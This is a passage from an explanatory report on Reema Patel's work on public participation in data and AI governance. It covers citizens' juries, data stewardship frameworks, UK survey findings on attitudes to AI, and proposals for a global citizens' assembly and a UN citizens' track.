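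There is a reasonable case for keeping juries advisory. If the scans leaked, patients could not vote the jurors out or sue them, and the hospital would still be legally responsible. A veto would also make it much more tempting to manipulate the choice of jurors and witnesses. Patel and the co-authors think the lower levels of the scale, information and consultation, may be enough where public support is already strong. They also present participation as an addition to legal rights rather than a replacement for them, so a jury could not authorise the hospital to share scans unlawfully.

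### When the decision has already been made

Participation can also do harm by making a decision look legitimate when the organisation would have gone ahead anyway. The framework's example is Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, planned to develop part of the waterfront with the public agency Waterfront Toronto. To calm fears about surveillance, the company proposed a civic data trust, an independent body that would oversee data from the new district. This did not reassure the public. According to the framework, the offer came too late because it took the partnership itself for granted. Waterfront Toronto could have asked residents what they expected from such a partnership before entering into one.

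Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020 and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much public opposition contributed. The criticism of the timing does not depend on why the project ended, because people who can discuss only how a company will handle their data, and not whether it should have the data, have not had a say on the main question.

The authors' reply to this objection is that consultation can meet a higher standard, and that British courts already have one. The Gunning Principles, which take their name from a case against the London borough of Brent, set four requirements:

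- The organisation must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give people enough information to consider the proposals intelligently.
- It must give them enough time to respond.
- It must conscientiously take their responses into account before deciding.

Courts use these principles when a public body's consultation is challenged. If the invented hospital were a British public body and surveyed patients after signing the contract, it would fail the first principle. The authors interpret the fourth as including a duty to report back, so the hospital would have to show that it had considered the responses and explain why it had followed some and not others. Patel had proposed much the same for economic policy in 2018. A duty to report back makes ignoring people more embarrassing and gives them something specific to contest, though it doesn't force an organisation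 to change its decision.

The principles would not have solved the problem in Toronto, even if the courts had jurisdiction there. They govern how public bodies consult, but many of the organisations with the most data are private companies. They also require public bodies to give people a fair hearing, but not to share power with them. A hospital could satisfy all four principles, reject everything its patients had asked for and still win a legal challenge.

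### What has happened since 2021

Three years later, the institute reviewed the field's development in *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship* (Field Reid and Modhvadia, 2024). Patel had left by then, but she led the wider research programme and wrote the foreword, so the review is not an independent test of the framework. It does describe the framework's problems fairly openly.

Field Reid and Modhvadia searched for publications and projects on the subject, kept 262 and sorted them into the five levels. Half fell into the top two, with 27 percent at "collaborate" and 23 percent at "empower". Another 16 percent were at "consult", 14 percent at "involve" and 11 percent at "inform", and the rest were unclear. The search terms favoured participatory work and many of the entries were proposals, so these figures don't show that half of all data projects share power. Data trusts, in which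 a trustee manages people's data rights on their behalf, were the most common legal structure, but only 28 percent of the entries about them described something that anybody had put into practice.

The reviewers also had trouble applying the levels. They often could not tell collaboration from empowerment, because public documents rarely show who has the final say. They classed Wellcome's framework for governing a mental-health databank as "involve", one level below the 2021 report's rating of the planned databank. If the institute's own researchers find the levels this hard to apply, an organisation could easily claim a higher one than it deserves. Several experts they interviewed worried about "participation washing", in which people take part but change nothing.

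Money has been a serious obstacle, as the 2021 report predicted. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, let delivery and taxi drivers pool data from their phones to check whether the platforms were paying them fairly. Drivers downloaded its app 20,000 times and used the data to campaign for better conditions, but the cooperative could not support itself and closed. Its members voted on the closing plans. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, which require much less from people and have city government support, were still in use in 2024.

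Field Reid and Modhvadia concluded that the promised benefits of data trusts and cooperatives had not yet appeared, and that there was too little evidence to say whether participatory stewardship works. They left that question to a later project. This is disappointing after three years of growing interest, and it means the framework is still better supported as a way of describing power than as advice on what to do.

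The reviewers also replaced the framework's term "beneficiaries" with "data subjects" and "affected people", because the law gives the two groups different rights. The old term was awkward because it included people whom a use of data would harm. More importantly, the reviewers no longer assume that more participation is always better. The 2021 framework puts direct control by the people affected at the top, but many of them lack the time or interest to run a data cooperative. A trusted organisation acting for them may serve them better, although the reviewers did not work out what makes such an organisation trustworthy.

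The law does little to support participation above the lowest levels. Data protection law requires organisations to tell people how they use their data. For some risky new technologies, it also requires them to seek people's views "where appropriate", but the reviewers found that organisations rarely do so. The law does not require them to explain what they did with the answers. Britain has weakened even the duty to inform. The reviewers warned that the Data (Use and Access) Bill would let researchers, including commercial ones, reuse personal data without telling people if telling them would take "disproportionate effort". Parliament passed the bill in 2025.

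## Public attitudes research at Ipsos and the proposal for a global citizens' assembly

At Ipsos, Patel headed deliberative work for clients including the NHS and the Government Office for Science. Some of these projects addressed questions that the stewardship framework had left to each organisation, such as who should decide on access to health records. Ipsos credits several of the projects to other staff, so they are better evidence of the company's work than of Patel's own views.

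### Health data and waiting lists

The NHS AI Lab, the health service's programme for developing and testing AI, wanted to know how the public thought decisions should be made about who may use patients' data for research. Mackie and Weigold's *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made* describes a dialogue that Ipsos ran for the Lab with the Open Data Institute and Imperial College Health Partners. The same 47 people met online for four workshops over three weeks and compared three approaches: delegated decisions, which somebody makes on behalf of patients; collective decisions, which people make as part of a larger group; and individual decisions, which each person makes for themselves or for someone they care for.

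In the earlier example of a hospital with 200,000 chest scans, a committee could approve the AI company's request (delegated), patients could vote on the terms (collective), or the hospital could ask every patient for permission (individual). Asking everybody gives each patient the most control, but many would never reply. If the patients who didn't reply came mainly from a few groups, the software would learn less about those groups and might work worse for them.

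Participants thought no approach was perfect and often suggested a combination. For example, a panel could set the terms while any patient could still withdraw. They also asked how much patients would need to understand and how incentives would affect who took part. Combining approaches sounds sensible but leaves open what should happen when the panel approves a project that many patients dislike. Participants did not have to settle this, because the Lab was looking for priorities for further research.

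Before the 2024 general election, Patel summarised Ipsos deliberations on the cost of living, regional growth, net zero and the NHS in *Informing the 2024 Election Agenda* (Patel, 2024). The deliberation most relevant to AI took place in Coventry and Warwickshire, where participants discussed how the NHS should rank people on its waiting lists. They broadly accepted using data about a patient's own condition, but disagreed about social determinants of health, meaning circumstances such as income and housing that affect how ill people become.

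Suppose two people need the same hip operation, and one lives in a poor district where patients tend to get sicker while they wait. Moving the whole district up the list might narrow the gap in health between rich and poor, but it would also put a fairly healthy resident ahead of a sicker person elsewhere. Participants worried about this sort of generalisation, and about unintended consequences for certain groups. Like the RSA's jurors, they wanted enough human involvement to limit bias. Patel does not report how many people took each side, so it is hard to judge how deep the disagreement was.

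### What the commissioner has to risk

In its 2024 response to Labour's interest in citizens' juries, Ipsos also set conditions for whoever commissions one. The commissioner must have a clear question that is really up for discussion and a decision for the answer to inform, and must afterwards tell participants and the wider public what has changed as a result. The exercise is likely to be tokenistic unless the commissioner meets these conditions and policymakers accept the risk of discomfort, as Ipsos wants them to.

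The byline is Michelle Mackie's, although Patel had argued since 2018 for a public reply to citizens' recommendations. Ipsos sells this kind of work, so its warning that a badly run jury can reduce trust deserves some credit. By Ipsos's own conditions, the NHS AI Lab dialogue had a clear question but put the commissioner at little risk, because no company would gain or lose access to patients' data as a result of what the 47 people concluded.

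### Public Voices in AI

Patel then worked on Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and aimed to bring public views into AI research, development and policy. In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, Oman lists Patel in a team of 16 and names Elgon Social as a partner, alongside the Digital Good Network, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and University College London.

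Elgon Social's clearest contribution is to the programme's framework for including people in AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *A Framework and Self Assessment Workbook, Public Voices in AI* links to the framework on Elgon Social's website. The framework extends the approach of the 2021 stewardship framework from data to AI. Responsible AI UK's *Public Voices in AI* describes it as covering different stages of AI and arranging ways of engaging people from "low power" to "high power". These labels are more direct than "involve" and "collaborate", but organisations still assess themselves.

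The programme also tried to include the public in its own research. A fund paid for projects led by community organisations, which worked with people who are harmed by AI or whom researchers tend to overlook. The campaign group Connected by Data ran an advisory panel of six members of the public, which its *Public Voices in AI* describes. On the panel's advice, the team turned its review of existing evidence into a webtoon, an online comic. This changed how the team presented its findings, but not what any AI developer did.

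For that review, Oman and Sara Cannizzaro examined 320 pieces of evidence on public experiences of AI and attitudes to it. They looked at what people had told researchers, and at who had done the research and why. Researchers who were positive about AI tended to find that the public was too, while critics tended to find that people were worried. Oman concludes that researchers' motives and methods affect their results. That is probably right, though some critics may have become critical because of what they found.

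Oman also describes "inclusion washing", in which researchers target a particular group to give the impression that it accepts a technology. In one case, researchers reported that Black women supported AI in breast cancer diagnosis after approaching only Black women and wording the questions in a way that made this finding easy to get. Other research suggests that Black women suffer most from misdiagnosis, so their apparent endorsement could badly mislead a health service. Oman and Cannizzaro also complain in *Re-viewing evidence as call to action* that researchers recruit extra people from minorities but then fail to design or analyse the study with them in mind.

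### What people in Britain think now

The programme tried to avoid this in its own survey. In November 2024, NatCen, a social research organisation, questioned UK adults on a panel it recruits by random sampling, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The 3,513 respondents included extra numbers of people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), the survey asked about eight specific uses of AI, six of them repeated from a survey two years earlier.

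Concern about all six had risen, while views of their overall benefits had hardly changed. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 percent, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Eighty-eight percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. Procedures for appealing a decision would reassure 65 percent, and more information about how AI contributed to it would reassure 61 percent.

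The extra recruitment revealed differences between groups. Thirty-nine percent of the general population were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people. People on lower incomes saw less benefit than richer people in every use of AI the survey covered.

Half of respondents said current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), the programme's advisory panel wrote that fewer than a quarter felt represented, so the remaining quarter or so presumably had no clear opinion. This is good evidence that people feel left out, but not that they want citizens' juries or that a jury would make them feel included.

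*The British reserve* (2026), which reports on a newer Ipsos survey of 32 countries, suggests that British attitudes have cooled further. In Great Britain, 62 percent of people feel nervous about products and services that use AI, and only 29 percent feel excited, 8 points fewer than in 2025. The share who think such products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026. The two surveys' findings on benefits seem to conflict, but the earlier survey asked about specific uses of AI, while the newer one asked about AI products in general, over a longer period. Their findings on openness are more similar, with 85 percent of British respondents in the newer survey wanting companies to disclose their use of AI.

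These figures complicate Patel's claim that developers need public legitimacy. Half of the British respondents said they used AI tools they did not fully trust. By late 2024, 40 percent of UK adults had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while concern about AI was growing. Companies can evidently gain millions of users without winning broad trust. Patel's claim is stronger for public services, where people cannot easily choose another provider and an outcry can lead ministers to cancel a project, as happened with care.data.

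### The argument for a global assembly

In March 2025, as Public Voices in AI was ending, Patel and Rich Wilson proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI in an article for Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy. Wilson helps run the Iswe Foundation, which organises global citizens' assemblies. Patel and Wilson argued that power over AI is global while national rivalry shuts the public out of decisions about it, and that the assembly should give the public a part in those decisions.

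A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most capable models, which affect people in nearly every country. A British jury can advise the British government, but it has no standing with a company in California or Beijing, and it cannot speak for people in other countries. In the Ipsos survey, 51 percent of people across the 32 countries felt excited about AI products, far more than in Britain, so a global assembly might well be more enthusiastic about AI than a British one.

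The second part creates a problem for the conclusion, because if governments exclude their own citizens for fear of falling behind a rival, they have the same reason to ignore an assembly of foreigners. Patel and Wilson's proposal therefore depends on the assembly weakening that rivalry, perhaps by showing that people in competing countries want similar limits. This could happen, but nobody has tried it with AI yet.

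### The assembly on food and climate

Patel's role in the global assembly is somewhat unclear. A Tech Policy Press biography describes Patel as directing the Global Citizens' Assembly, while People Powered, a network that promotes participatory democracy, says only that Patel works on its climate assembly, which Iswe leads. Patel had previously directed an international programme of public engagement on climate for the UK's presidency of the COP26 climate summit.

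The assembly's first topic was food and climate. In September 2025 the organisers used an algorithm to pick points on a world map, weighted by population and slightly favouring regions threatened by climate change. Local organisations looked for potential members near those points, and the organisers chose 105 of them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. The method reached people who would not be on any international mailing list, but the membership depended heavily on whom the local organisations approached.

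Members came from more than 60 countries and met online, grouped by time zone, in 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* says each member had a local host who helped with translation and practical problems. The members' question was what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everybody has enough while the world tackles climate change.

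The assembly's members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 percent support. In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), Wilson says the longest argument was about farm subsidies. Members eventually asked governments to spend at least three-quarters of these subsidies on rewarding sustainable practice. They also voted to phase down industrial animal farming, and support for that position rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly.

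Wilson takes this shift as proof that people reach such conclusions by themselves when they have time and evidence. The shift shows that many members changed their minds, but understanding why would require a close look at the evidence and the witnesses, both of which Wilson's own organisation helped to provide.

Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, officially supported the assembly, but members first met two months after the summit. The organisers presented the recommendations at London Climate Action Week in June 2026 and hope to influence the UN climate process. Wilson writes that whether governments listen "is up to them". Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global governance built by you. And her. And them* lists AI governance as a possible subject for a later assembly.

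The organizers of an assembly on AI would also have to decide whom to over-represent. If seats followed population exactly, each of the 105 members would represent about 79 million people. India would have 18 or 19 seats, the United States about four and Britain one at most. This would be fair to individuals, but it would give very few seats to Americans, whose government has the most influence over the leading AI companies. American politicians could then easily dismiss the assembly's conclusions.

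### The case for local assemblies

The main objection to a global assembly is that nobody has the authority to carry out its conclusions. *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) raised this objection in response to earlier proposals, shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Stefaan Verhulst studies data governance, and Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. They support deliberation but write that there is "no public authority with teeth" at global level. International bodies can publish principles about AI but have little power to enforce them.

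Verhulst and Chwalisz add that global assemblies tend to produce vague advice. They cite an earlier global assembly on climate, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements, one of which called on all governments to uphold the Paris Agreement. They found little concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for participants.

Verhulst and Chwalisz prefer what they call AI localism, in which cities, regions and other local bodies govern the AI that affects their residents. Verhulst's organisation maintains a database of 153 examples. Local people know how a system works in their own schools or hospitals, and their values may differ from those of people elsewhere. They can also see whether the council does what they asked, which gives them better grounds for trust. Verhulst and Chwalisz want more local and regional assemblies, training for the people who take part in them, and citizens'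 assemblies on European Union policy. They would spend the money on local work first, though they don't reject global governance.

The complaint about vagueness is somewhat weaker now, because the 2026 assembly's target for farm subsidies is specific enough to check whether a government has met it. The complaint about authority is as strong as before, because no world parliament exists that could put a global assembly's recommendations to a referendum. Supporters of citizens' assemblies, including Ipsos and Wilson, point to Ireland, where assemblies helped to resolve disputes over same-sex marriage and abortion. But the Irish assemblies reported to a parliament that could call a referendum, and voters then made the final decisions.

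Localism also has a gap, because a city can decide whether its hospitals buy a diagnostic system or its police use facial recognition, but not how a company trains a model or how quickly it releases the next one. If a dangerous model is available everywhere, a careful city gains little from refusing to buy it. The European Union is a better candidate than either a city or the world, because it can pass laws that bind any company that wants to sell to its 450 million people.

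A global assembly might also work without a world government if companies agreed to follow its advice. A handful of firms control the most advanced models, so their consent would have a large effect. But they could withdraw it just as easily, and would be most tempted to do so when following the advice was expensive.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

Even an assembly with real authority would be much better at some decisions about AI than at others. Suppose a company finds that criminals are using its newest model to break into hospital computers. Within hours, engineers must figure out how the attack works, and somebody must decide whether to switch the model off. An assembly that meets over several weeks cannot do either job, and explaining the weakness to 100 people could help the next attacker.

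Ordinary people can decide before an emergency how much risk they will accept in return for AI's benefits. They could say when a regulator may order a shutdown, how long it may last and whom the regulator must inform. Officials could then act quickly within those limits, and another assembly could examine afterwards whether the company and the regulator had kept to them. The 88 percent who want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous product have not said when anyone should use it, and a survey is a poor way to find out.

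This division of work is sensible, but it does not solve the problem of authority. An assembly reviewing an emergency would need the company's records, and a company with something to hide would not volunteer them. A government would have to be willing to pass a law that compels disclosure.

### The citizens' track

A proposal to connect local deliberation to global decisions was published in July 2026, which coincided with the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Davies summarises the plan in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The plan takes its name from a track that the COP30 presidency launched for climate. Communities and countries would hold their own assemblies on AI, some deliberation would take place across borders, and international bodies would create "docking points" where they would have to hear the results and engage with them.

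Tim Davies of Connected by Data, Octavia Field Reid of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Susan Oman and Rich Wilson wrote the proposal, and Patel does not appear to have been directly involved. Patel had worked with Field Reid and Oman on Public Voices in AI, and had joined Wilson in making the case for a global assembly. According to Davies's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Citizens' Assembly also co-organised a workshop on the plan at the UN's Geneva offices on 8 July. These links suggest that Patel's earlier work influenced the proposal.

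The proposal comes with a collection of more than 80 public engagement projects on AI from the past five years. They involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The average is about 2,500 people per project, far more than a citizens' jury can hold, so some of the projects must have been much larger than the usual mini-public. The collection shows plenty of local work to connect, but the participation figures don't show whether that work affected decisions.

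The plan partly accommodates Verhulst and Chwalisz's position, because it starts with local assemblies and provides a channel for the assemblies' findings. A docking point at the UN Dialogue would also provide the public reply that Ipsos asks of anyone who commissions a jury. It would not provide enforcement, because the Dialogue is a place for discussion that has little power and cannot regulate AI companies. The proposal would achieve more if national governments and the EU also adopted docking points, with a duty to respond before they made a law or bought a system.

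The track is mostly a plan so far. The University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry and two other organisations provided initial funding, but supporters contributed much of the work in kind. In late July, Davies was still outlining a delivery unit to build the necessary networks, according to Connected by Data (2026). The organisers' next target is the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027.
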